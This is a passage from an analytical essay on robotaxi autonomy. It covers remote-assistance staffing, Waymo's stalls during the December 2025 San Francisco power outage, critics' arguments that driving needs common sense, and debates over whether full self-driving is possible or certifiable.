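| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | Not published | Not published | No |
| Nuro | United States | Not published | Not published | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pittsburgh | Not published | Not published | No |

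Waymo told Markey that the rate of help requests is a trade secret, that it has fallen materially over time, and that the raw number of requests is not very informative because the software resolves most of them itself. The last point is reasonable, but it is a reason to publish the number of requests that people answer. Outsiders also can't learn much from a fall in the rate without knowing where it started.

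Waymo's staffing limits how often its cars can get human help. Seventy people on duty round the clock work 11,760 hours a week, while the cars drive about 4 million miles, or 340 miles per staff hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and workers never paused, they could answer one request every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be lower, since workers have idle moments and other duties. Brooks writes that robotaxis are "believed" to need help every few miles but gives no source. The staffing figures don't confirm this, but they don't rule it out, especially if many answers take only a few seconds.

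The website Human Progress draws a more favourable conclusion from the same figures, arguing that 70 people could not cover 3,000 cars unless the cars handled nearly everything themselves. This is correct as a statement about time, since with the whole fleet on the road, each car would get an average of 1.4 minutes of a worker's attention per hour. But a car could use that time in one long request or a dozen short ones.

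The other companies have released only partial data. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The drop shows that its software got better at handling these obstacles, but not how many remote interactions remain. According to Brooks, Cruise admitted before it closed that people intervened a few percent of the time.

State filings give a rough measure of how often Zoox's cars need human help. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, requires companies to report "stoppage events", in which a car stops for two minutes or more and can't proceed without outside help. Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles these filings, lists 935 driverless stoppage records for Zoox in the second quarter of 2026 and 50,433 driverless trips, or about one stoppage for every 54 trips. That count excludes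 requests that a worker answers within two minutes. Waymo claims confidentiality for its stoppage data, so the public can't compare the two companies. The California DMV requires separate reports on how often people take over from the software, but only for testing, so they don't cover cars in commercial service.

### How many people a fleet needs

The number of people a fleet keeps busy depends on three quantities:

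$$B = \frac{N\,r\,s}{3600}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cars on the road, $r$ is how many requests each sends per hour, $s$ is how many seconds of a worker's time each request takes, and $B$ is the average number of workers busy at once. If 1,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help once an hour, $B$ is 1,000 × 1 × 30 ÷ 3,600, or about 8. If each car needs that help every five minutes, $r$ is 12 and $B$ is 100.

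Because requests arrive at random, a company needs some spare staff. By the standard queueing formula, cars in the once-an-hour case would wait an average of 34 seconds with nine workers and between one and two seconds with twelve. Twelve workers would therefore seem like plenty on every ordinary day.

The difficulty comes when something makes all the cars need help at once. Suppose the company has twelve workers on duty, and the cars start needing help after every five minutes of driving and must wait for an answer before going on. Twelve workers can answer 1,440 requests an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once every 42 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the rest, so at any moment nearly 900 cars are stationary, although the software in each one is working as its engineers intended.

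### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asked a person to confirm that the car could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the outage produced "a concentrated spike" in these requests.

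Waymo (2026) later told the Public Utilities Commission that its cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, their requests for help began to far exceed the usual volume, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

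SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Most of them came after Waymo had suspended the service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city accepts that it can't cleanly separate the harm the cars did from the harm the power cut did, but adds that its staff were too busy to record everything.

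Experts interviewed for Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the mobile network had failed, cutting the cars off from their helpers. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

The size of the backlog is still a little puzzling, because seventy workers who spend 30 seconds on each request can answer 8,400 an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. Unless Waymo had far fewer people on duty in December than in February, the requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or gone to a small group with the right certificate. Stuck cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre, points out that freeing one car may require moving another first,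 which is awkward for assistants who deal with each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in cars' requests for help at dark traffic lights, and can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out" at them, Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also told the city it had improved its staffing for surges, but would not say how many people it had added.

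Dropping the confirmation removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a check that Waymo had added out of caution. Brooks compares the check to a debugging feature that engineers would normally stop needing before launching at scale. Waymo says the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, which is fairly good evidence that the check was unnecessary. However, people had approved some of those crossings, and by the rule of three, the true incident rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300.

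The fix also applies only to dark traffic lights. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks show, according to KQED. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, which could take out the mobile network as well as the lights. Companies design their cars to pull over if they lose the connection. That is sensible for one car but could block evacuation routes if hundreds did it at once. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Since July 2026, California law has required an emergency phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

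### Brooks's objection

Brooks, who has published dated forecasts about driverless cars since 2018, argues that companies have quietly changed what "self-driving" means. The term used to describe a car with no driver on board and no remote driver sending it instructions. Today's robotaxis appear to passengers to work that way, but people elsewhere help them out of situations they can't handle. Brooks thinks the companies haven't delivered the technology they promised, although everyone believes they have.

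SAE's definition of Level 4 allows remote help, so Brooks is wrong that such help falls short of Level 4. But most passengers don't have SAE's definition in mind, and Brooks is right that the cars haven't reached full autonomy. Reimer similarly told Sataua that what Waymo does "is highly automated" but "is not autonomous driving".

The other half of the objection concerns money. A driverless taxi is attractive because it saves a driver's wages, and every helper reduces that saving. Brooks therefore predicts that the rate of human intervention will determine whether Waymo and Zoox make a profit.

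This objection seems doubtful if it counts only remote assistance. Waymo has one assistant on duty for about 43 cars. If each assistant cost $29 an hour, the wage Jalopnik reports for a depot worker in the Bay Area, remote assistance would cost about 67 cents per car per hour, or twice that per working car if half the fleet were parked. A driver at the same wage would cost $29 an hour. Physical help is probably a much larger expense. If each of Waymo's 14 cities had just one depot of 70 workers, the company would need 980 depot workers, or about one for every four cars in a fleet of 3,800. As Brooks points out, ordinary taxi drivers do much of this work themselves, so the objection is stronger when it also counts cleaners and mechanics.

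### Is advice a form of driving?

Companies reply that giving occasional advice is not driving. Aurora compares its remote assistants to dispatchers, who have long advised truck drivers about road closures without driving the trucks themselves. In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its programme, and the auditors confirmed that the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance.

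The reply is strongest on crashes. An answer that takes several seconds can't stop a car from hitting a child who runs into the road, so remote workers can't be the reason Waymos avoid so many collisions. They may prevent a few indirectly by directing cars away from confusing places, but the software does the braking and swerving.

A car is less able to reject bad advice when its software needs a fact. If a worker suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the sensors detect the cyclist and the car can refuse. But if the software asks whether a school bus has its signals on because it can't tell, it has little to check the answer against. The worker's "No" in Austin decided whether the car waited or went, and that decision is as much a part of driving as steering. Markey's office uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore bad advice. Matthew Wansley, a law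 professor who studies automotive technology, told Axios after the power cut that remote help "may be more critical to safe operation than we know". To find out, regulators would need to know how often a car can't go on until somebody answers, and how often the answer is wrong.

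## Does driving require an understanding of people?

A remote worker who tells a car whether a school bus is loading children supplies a fact that most adults would take in at a glance. Some critics of driverless cars think driving is full of such facts, because so much of it consists of working out what other people are doing and what they will do next. Their argument runs like this:

1. Road users do more than follow rules. They also signal, give way, bluff and improvise.
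2. Responding to them well takes common sense about what people want.
3. Machines don't have that common sense.
4. So machines will fail wherever the rules run out.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else can substitute for common sense. A driver who doesn't know why a child is standing at the kerb can still avoid hitting the child by always passing slowly enough to stop. The argument therefore depends on how well machines now understand people and on how much of driving they can do without that understanding.

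### Who goes first

Much of the direct evidence comes from Barry Brown, a professor of human-computer interaction, and colleagues who study video of automated cars moment by moment. For a paper published in 2023, Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed from the back seat. One recording, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), shows a family of four at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. The approaching car slows, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, and then the car starts moving too. They jump back onto the pavement while the passenger rolls down a window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

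Most adults would read the wave as "you go first", but the software didn't act on it. It also didn't allow for how the family would interpret its stop. Pedestrians take a car that has stopped and waited to be letting them cross, so a driver who then decides to go has to check that nobody has started towards the road. Engineers could prevent this danger without teaching the software about politeness, by keeping a car that has stopped for pedestrians still while any of them is moving towards the road. Interpreting the wave is harder, because a similar hand movement can mean "hello" or "stop".

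Brown's team named the broader pattern the halting problem, a pun on a theorem about computer programs. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes a self-driving car that halts, and nobody can tell whether it is giving way. It appears to wait for another car but starts just as that car does, and the two end up stuck. Brown has since filmed driverless cars in the United States, and in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) he describes the same trouble at four-way stops. The cars wait a very long time before setting off, and sometimes they set off at the same time as somebody else and stop again.

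Some of this is a matter of reaction speed, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose two drivers reach a four-way stop together. Each sets off at a random moment in the next two seconds, and each needs half a second to notice that the other has moved. If their starts fall within half a second of each other, both are moving and both have to brake. The chance of that is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1.5}{2}\right)^2 \approx 0.44$$

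If a machine that notices movement in a tenth of a second replaces one of the drivers, the chance of a standoff falls to about 27%. In about four-fifths of the remaining standoffs, the machine moved first and the person didn't notice in time. A quick machine therefore helps, but preventing most of the remaining standoffs depends on whether people can tell what the machine is doing.

Real drivers do much better than 44% because they don't start at random. One noses forward, and the other waits. In *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting* (The Conversation, January 2024), Brown lists five elements of movement that designers can use this way: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Combined, they can signal an offer, an acceptance or urgency. Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding them, adds that a car should accelerate promptly when people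 make room for it. Human interaction has no "time-out mode", she told Stockholm University, so a vehicle that stops because its software is uncertain can create a new problem.

The videos show that these failures happen but not how often. Enthusiasts choose what to film and post, and the 2023 footage comes from software that companies have since replaced many times. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* (2023) reports that the footage showed Waymos and Teslas, and Tesla's system at the time needed a supervising driver. Brown's 2026 account suggests that the trouble at four-way stops has continued in later versions, but it doesn't include a count either. Measuring progress would require filming the same junctions every year and calculating the share of crossings that end in a standoff, for human drivers as well.

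Brown, Pelikan and Broth found similar trouble away from the road, in six hours of video they recorded of robots cleaning the floors of a large European airport. In one scene, a couple have just reunited outside the toilets when a robot drives into their luggage. They move the bags out of its way, and the robot then stops in front of the toilet door. The researchers think passengers avoid such problems by drawing on their own experience. Anyone who has waited outside a toilet with heavy bags can guess what another person standing there is doing. The researchers accept that engineers might program or simulate some of this knowledge, and that these robots may not be especially advanced.

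The robots mostly avoided collisions and caused only short delays, partly because people made up for their shortcomings. Passengers walked round them, and the cleaning staff spent part of their working day supervising and repositioning them. Road users presumably make some of the same allowances for driverless cars. If so, a car's record in traffic partly reflects the patience of the people around it, and small delays could add up as fleets grow.

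### A truck on a steep street

The Waymo that met a delivery truck outside Brooks's house in November 2025 had trouble with more than timing. The truck was facing uphill, with its driver working on a nine-foot load at the back, and the Waymo was coming down. Brooks is sure that any human driver would have understood the scene and turned round. The reasoning, partly Brooks's own and partly a reconstruction from the account, would go something like this:

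- Somebody is moving that load, even if nobody is in view, and may step out from behind the truck.
- The load sticks out and will move, so a gap that is wide enough now may not be in ten seconds.
- The truck won't reverse down a steep hill. When the delivery is over it will drive up, towards the car, so waiting here is no use.
- The man walking straight at the car isn't trying to cross. He wants it to back up, and he will still want that in a minute.

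This takes no unusual skill, only a rough idea of what a delivery is and why a stranger might walk towards a car. The Waymo's collision avoidance worked, at least with Brooks, since the car backed away, but it then tried again, and again after that. Software would behave this way if it treated Brooks as an obstacle that had moved rather than as a person with a message.

One encounter can't show how common such mistakes are, and Brooks is a long-standing sceptic. He also says the car had not seen the truck's driver, which only Waymo's logs could confirm. The case is still useful because the rules of the road were no help. A car may pass a stopped truck if there is room, but passing this one was a bad idea because of what the people involved were about to do.

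### What the critics mean by common sense

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the common-sense argument to cars in a 2019 essay for *Aeon* magazine, which The Next Web republished in 2021 as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can*. In her example, a driver comes round a curve and finds something in the road. Most people would drive over a paper bag, steer round broken glass, stop for a dog and carry on towards a flock of pigeons, which will fly off. They might drive through a heap of snow but go round a snowman.

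Human drivers use what Mitchell called common sense, meaning broad knowledge of the world and the ability to adapt it to new circumstances. Mitchell doubted that more training data or more rules would supply it, since much of this knowledge is unwritten and people aren't conscious of having it. Babies acquire it early. Within about five months they know that a hidden object still exists, and by 18 months they can recognise that another person needs help.

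In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote of an "endless array of edge cases" and called for new methods to cope with them. Brown argues in the 2024 article that the industry wrongly assumes the number of unusual situations is finite. There may always be new ones, and people handle those with judgement instead of repeating what they did in the most similar case.

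Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who advised NHTSA on safety, complains that industry and government lack technical understanding. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she links automotive AI to at least 25 confirmed deaths in the United States since 2016. The tally apparently includes driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a driver must supervise, so it mixes the software's mistakes with those of inattentive drivers. It is therefore weak evidence on whether a driverless car understands people.

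Igal Raichelgauz concedes much more in a newer version of the argument, his 2026 opinion article *Autonomous cars need common sense*. He accepts that driverless cars outperform human drivers in many situations, but says they still fail "in ways that no human would".

Some of the failures fit that description. Brown points out that a driver who has hit someone knows the person is still there even when out of sight, and would stop and check. In 2023 a Cruise car instead pulled over, dragging a pedestrian with it. In May 2026 a Waymo obeyed a police officer's signal to stop, then moved off once passing traffic had hidden the officer. That looks like a failure to grasp that hidden people still exist, which babies know, but a more ordinary fault, such as an instruction that expired after a few seconds, would look the same from outside. A driver who had never seen a police traffic break would probably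 still guess from the weaving patrol cars that the police wanted everybody to stay behind.

Mitchell's predictions for cars have held up less well. In the 2019 essay, Mitchell expected a lack of common sense to be the main obstacle to deploying fully autonomous cars widely. Raichelgauz puts Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars, which complete hundreds of thousands of rides a week. These cars are not fully autonomous, in that they can't drive everywhere without help, so the prediction isn't strictly false, but a lack of common sense has not prevented a large driverless service. Mitchell also described cars that brake hard for harmless objects and surprise the drivers behind them. There is no sign of that now in Waymo's rear-end crash figures.

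### Attention in place of understanding

A car that understands people less well than a teenager does could still hit fewer of them, partly because it reacts faster and never stops looking.

Mitchell gives the example of a ball bouncing into the street, from which a person can infer that a child may follow. Suppose a person and a machine are both driving at 25 miles per hour (11 metres per second) and can brake at 5 m/s². The person takes 1.5 seconds to react and the machine takes 0.3. If both wait until the child appears, the person needs about 29 metres to stop and the machine about 15. A person who understands what the ball means and reacts to it will stop sooner than a machine that waits for the child only if the ball appears more than 1.2 seconds before the child. A machine can also learn to slow down for balls if its training includes enough of them.

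The crash figures support this reply. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is especially large in crashes at intersections, where drivers negotiate with each other most, and in crashes with pedestrians. If misreading people often led to collisions, it should show up in these two kinds of crash. Many human crashes at intersections presumably happen because somebody didn't look or ran a red light, and constant attention prevents those whether or not the software understands what other people want.

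But attention prevents only some kinds of harm. Crash statistics would not include the family at the kerb, because the car didn't touch them, or a Waymo that stops in front of an ambulance. Excessive caution was behind most of the serious crashes that Waymo's cars have contributed to. One would also expect such caution from a driver that sees very well but has a weak grasp of what others intend, since stopping is the obvious response to a confusing scene. The argument from common sense therefore seems wrong as a prediction of frequent collisions but roughly right about blocked streets and confused pedestrians.

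### Learning manners from data

Another reply is that software can learn social behaviour without common sense, just as it learns to stay in lane. If thousands of recordings show a pedestrian waving and then staying on the kerb while the car goes past, a prediction network can learn that people who wave usually stay put, without needing a concept of politeness.

Researchers were divided about this a few years ago. In *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars* (Communications of the ACM, about 2022), Gustav Markkula of the University of Leeds said the main remaining challenge was the lack of an implicit understanding of human behaviour. The psychologist Peter Hancock thought engineers could train a system to recognise cues such as eye contact, or the lack of it, but that this would take years and massive computing power.

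Waymo's cars have changed since then. For years, a Waymo that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car would wait for the other to go. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes more assertive driving in San Francisco by late 2025. At a multilane four-way stop, one Waymo avoided waiting its turn by setting off alongside the car next to it, a trick that human drivers use. A regular passenger, who had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, had stopped taking Waymos downtown but now found that they manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver.

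The change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars disrupt traffic and could not have served a city as busy as San Francisco. He gave the example of a stopped delivery truck. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and a person stuck behind the truck would go round it, as Waymo's cars now do.

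This is fairly good evidence that machines can take part in the give and take of traffic, but weaker evidence that they understand it, because Waymo could have produced the new behaviour by training on more human driving or by changing how the planning software weighs delay against risk. Bindley's examples are also anecdotes from the San Francisco area, and some are unflattering. One car made an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers, another changed lanes without signalling, and a pedestrian described a Waymo accelerating the moment he had passed its front bumper. Waymo wouldn't comment on particular incidents. A more assertive car causes fewer standoffs but probably startles more people, unless the software also gets better at predicting who is about to move.

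Brooks met the Waymo on the steep street in the same autumn. The car may have been doing what Ludwick described, going round a stopped delivery truck because that is usually right. A person would have known that this delivery was an exception. Learning from data should work best for manners that appear in thousands of recordings, and worst for behaviour that few recordings would contain, such as a man walking towards a car to make it reverse. People may also treat a car differently when nobody is in the driver's seat, so recordings of human drivers can be a misleading guide to how others will behave around it.

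### Reasoning in words

Language models might help with the exceptions, because people have written a great deal about deliveries, snowmen and school buses. Mitchell's 2019 essay called the AI of its day "narrow and unreliable", but "narrow" no longer fits. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says of the progress that came from training on huge amounts of language and images, "I never would've dreamed it." In the same interview, Mitchell accepts that an AI model was creative when it solved Paul Erdős's long-standing unit distance problem by joining two parts of mathematics in a way that people had not.

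Mitchell now questions how anyone can tell what such a system understands. Psychologists distinguish competence from performance, and a student who has memorised a textbook solution can perform without being competent. Mitchell describes an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. In a control experiment, it could still do the task without the diagrams, apparently because the wording of the questions gave away the answers. Language models can also write a coherent short story and then fail oddly on questions about it. Mitchell repeats an old saying in AI that easy things are hard and hard things are easy. The interview doesn't discuss cars, but the saying is a good reason not to assume a model that can write a mathematical proof can also read a cyclist's intentions.

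The tests on driving models are encouraging but limited. Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's model that writes out its reasoning, had 25% fewer close encounters in simulation than a version without the reasoning. It needed extra training to make its written reasoning match the path it drove, which suggests that a model can describe a scene sensibly and still drive in a way that doesn't fit the description.

Some benchmarks can't test social behaviour at all. For example, nuReasoning compares the model's path with a recording, so it can't produce a standoff, which requires two parties who keep responding to each other.

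Simulators with reactive traffic avoid that problem. Waymo says engineers can alter scenes in its world model with simple written prompts, so they could ask for a family that waves the car on. The test would then depend on whether the simulated family responds to the car's hesitation as a real family would.

Errors also matter more in a car than in a chatbot. Thirumalai told Axios that even the best models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods, and that a car can't "hit refresh". Waymo runs extra checks on each path for problems such as collisions and broken traffic laws, but these would probably not catch a car that misunderstood someone's wave and blocked the street.

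A better test would follow Mitchell's advice to run control experiments. Researchers could show a driving model the family at the kerb several times in a reactive simulator, changing only whether the adults wave the car on or keep their hands in their pockets. A model that uses the wave should drive past more often when it sees one. If the model mentions the wave in its written reasoning but stops just as often either way, it has learned to describe the gesture but not how to respond to it.

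## Is full autonomy possible at all?

If a driving model ignored a family's wave, engineers could presumably train it to do better. Some critics think that there will always be another such failure, and that no machine will ever drive unaided everywhere a competent person could. People often confuse this view with the weaker claims that nobody has achieved full autonomy yet and that it will never be profitable.

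### Not yet, not profitable or not possible

Almost everyone agrees that full autonomy does not exist yet. On 1 January 2026 Brooks wrote that "no one is claiming to have level 5". According to a Bloomberg Law report cited in *Testing System Intelligence* (2023), John Krafcik said when he was Waymo's chief executive that self-driving cars would not be ubiquitous for decades. His forecast is about how fast the cars will spread, and it does not rule out their eventually driving everywhere.

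A separate doubt is whether driverless cars can make money. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis are profitable. He thinks that if Waymo and Zoox both fail, American investors will shelve the idea for many years, "no matter how well the technology works". In Ziegler (2023), *When Will Cars Be Fully Self-Driving*, a *Wall Street Journal* panel discussion, Juergen Reers of the consulting firm Accenture said that sensors, maps and computing would make even a Level 4 vehicle "too costly for individual use". He expected shared shuttles instead, running day and night to cover the cost.

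People who doubt that full autonomy is possible usually say only that it may be impossible. On the same panel, Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said that Level 5 "may in fact never be possible", or was at least many years or decades away. He also said that more limited but very useful systems would come sooner, which has proved right. Zona-M's blog post *Full self-driving cars may never happen* (2020) reports a similar admission by the head of Volkswagen's autonomous driving division. Illah Nourbakhsh, a professor in Pittsburgh, went further and called the vision of driverless cars fiction in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's interview *Autonomous driving is fiction*.

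### The argument from complex systems

The most ambitious argument for a strict impossibility comes from Jobst Landgrebe, founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* is about artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable as a person. In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. To match human intelligence, engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
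2. Emulating a system takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system roughly as one that keeps evolving, has no fixed set of possible states, and has parts that depend on each other and on context. They compare the impossibility to that of a perpetual motion machine. Faster computers wouldn't help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has obtained. They kept this core argument in a revised second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) and defended it again this October in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026).

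Much of the 2026 paper concerns averages. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from Ole Peters, who studies the problem in economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is equally likely to grow by half or to shrink to 60% of what it was. The average growth per round across all players, and the growth a typical player gets over many rounds, are

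$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05, \qquad \sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the starting stake, but a typical player has about half a percent of the stake left. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money, so the average is useless for predicting what will happen to any one player.

Machine learning also relies on averages over past examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that distribution shift always undermines these averages, because human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that no past sample can represent. Good test results therefore do not guarantee good performance later.

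The 2026 paper doesn't mention driving, so its argument applies to cars only if traffic is itself a complex system. *Sicherheit, Komplexität, KI und autonomes Fahren, eine ganzheitliche Perspektive*, a German talk abstract from SafeTRANS, supports this premise by describing automated vehicles and their social setting as complex in the strict sense, with feedback, emergent behaviour and blurred boundaries. This seems right, since drivers react to one another, road crews rearrange the streets, and new kinds of vehicle appear. But the abstract concludes only that complexity severely limits traditional safety measures.

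Even with the extra premise, the argument fails because it assumes that software needs a predictive model of the whole system before it can drive. Traffic in Phoenix is complex in this sense too, yet Waymo's service operates there and has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

A car can manage without a model of what other people want because it only has to look a few seconds ahead and can then look again. Suppose a cyclist can speed up, brake or swerve at no more than 3 m/s². If the car predicts that the cyclist will keep the same speed and direction, the prediction will be off by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds, which is 1.5 centimetres after a tenth of a second, 1.5 metres after one second and 6 metres after two. Software that recalculates many times a second can therefore leave room for whatever the cyclist might do. This makes the car cautious,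 and too much caution leads to the blocked streets and standoffs described by critics who say cars need common sense.

Landgrebe and Smith could accept most of this. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) allows that machines can partially emulate complex systems, as a weather forecast does. *Certifiable AI* (Landgrebe, 2022) sets out a method for building reliable AI systems. Landgrebe points out that engineers can't model exactly how lift works, yet jets are the safest way to travel because engineers specify and test the conditions in which planes may take off, fly and land. The case for a Level 4 car with a carefully defined operational design domain is very similar.

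The remaining objection to full autonomy is that conditions change. A company running Level 4 cars can withdraw them when conditions drift from those it tested, but a fully autonomous car would have to cope. Landgrebe and Smith are correct that no past record guarantees it would. The same is true of human drivers, many of whom skid the first time they drive on ice. Landgrebe and Smith exempt people because, they argue, a brain can respond adequately to such changes "without any preparation", and they predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training.

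That prediction goes well beyond the mathematics, which shows only that success isn't guaranteed. It also fits poorly with recent results, such as an AI model solving Erdős's unit distance problem, which mathematicians had not solved. Landgrebe and Smith respond to such evidence by arguing that benchmark scores are misleading because test questions leak into training data. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems from a coding benchmark, and signs that models had memorised some answers. This is a good reason to distrust many test scores, but not crash counts, because driving systems can't be trained on traffic that hasn't happened yet.

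Another objection to Landgrebe and Smith's book is that brains obey physics and computers can simulate physics, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. They answer that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody could measure. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to copy a brain, but a carmaker doesn't need to copy one. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) notes that nobody knows how much of the brain's activity an intelligent machine would have to reproduce.

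### Does driving everywhere need human-level AI?

When Ziegler asked whether cars would ever reach Level 5, Reers answered that this "would require human-level artificial intelligence", and that there was no commonly accepted theory of how to get there. On this argument, full autonomy may still be possible, but it depends on a much bigger breakthrough.

Some enthusiasts agree with at least part of this view. The Next Web's *Why the dream of truly driverless cars is slowly dying* (2021) quotes Elon Musk as saying that general self-driving requires solving a major part of real-world AI, because people built roads for eyes and brains. Musk and Reers differ mainly on how soon that problem will be solved.

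The reasoning behind their shared premise is that a driver who goes everywhere will eventually need almost any human ability, such as reading a handwritten sign at a washed-out bridge or working out that a man waving a shirt is warning of a crash round the bend. City driving also produces scenes like these, but Waymo's cars can operate there without human-level AI because they are allowed to stop or ask a person for help.

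Rajkumar pointed out in 2023 that even if a camera network fails to recognise a kangaroo, radar and lidar still detect that something is there, so the car can slow down. He called treating driving entirely as an AI problem "a red herring", since engineers had automated aircraft and rail networks without AI. A car can avoid hitting things without understanding every scene, but to avoid stopping too often without help from remote workers, it would have to understand nearly all of them on its own. It therefore needs human-level ability mainly in a small share of scenes. How small is unclear, because companies don't publish how often people help their cars.

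Reers also said that AI could not handle unusual events because it "cannot reason and lacks intuition". That described driving software reasonably well in 2023, but less well by 2025, when Alpamayo-R1 was writing out its reasoning. If AI reaches human level, Reers's argument gives no reason to doubt full autonomy, apart from the difficulty of running such a model fast enough in a car.

### Can anyone certify a car for every road?

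The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests that the complexity argument may really show that intelligent systems "will forever defy attempts at formal safety guarantees". Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on checking designs automatically, has made a related complaint about driverless cars. His *Autonomous Systems* (2018) notes that older safety standards require conclusive evidence from a rigorous design method, which autonomous systems can't supply, and that carmakers certify their own automated features. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2019), he criticised manufacturers that year for treating a hundred million accident-free miles as proof of safety. In his lecture *Why is it so hard to make self-driving cars*, he adds that end-to-end AI doesn't provide strong enough guarantees.

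Sifakis calls for a new scientific foundation and does not claim that the task is hopeless. But others could extend his complaint into an impossibility argument. They could argue that a fully autonomous car must handle endlessly many situations and any test covers only some of them, so no test can show that a car is fully autonomous.

Nobody can test a car in every situation, but estimating its average crash rate doesn't require that, just as a pollster can estimate a country's opinion from a sample. If the test miles are a fair sample of future miles, the rule of three puts an upper limit on the crash rate, however many kinds of situation there are. A Level 5 car would be difficult to test this way because the sample would miss some of the roads and weather it has to handle.

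Suppose a car has 0.66 injury crashes per million miles on tested roads, about Waymo's rate, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. If 1% of its future miles are in untested conditions, its overall rate would match the human rate if it had about 310 injury crashes per million miles in those conditions, or one every 3,200 miles. If 5% of its miles are untested, the rates would match at one crash every 16,000 untested miles. A car could therefore be safer than human drivers on average but far more dangerous than they are in untested places, and people who live in those places would reasonably object.

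Applied literally, the demand for evidence about every situation would also rule out human drivers. An examiner watches a learner for a short time, usually in fair weather, and the licence then covers snow, mountains and motorways. Examiners can rely on such a short test because they know how people generalise. Someone who parks well and checks the mirrors will almost certainly recognise a horse. Nobody can yet make such inferences safely about software, which may handle a difficult junction and then drive between the cones of a closed lane. Machines therefore need more testing than people, but this doesn't mean that testing can't succeed.

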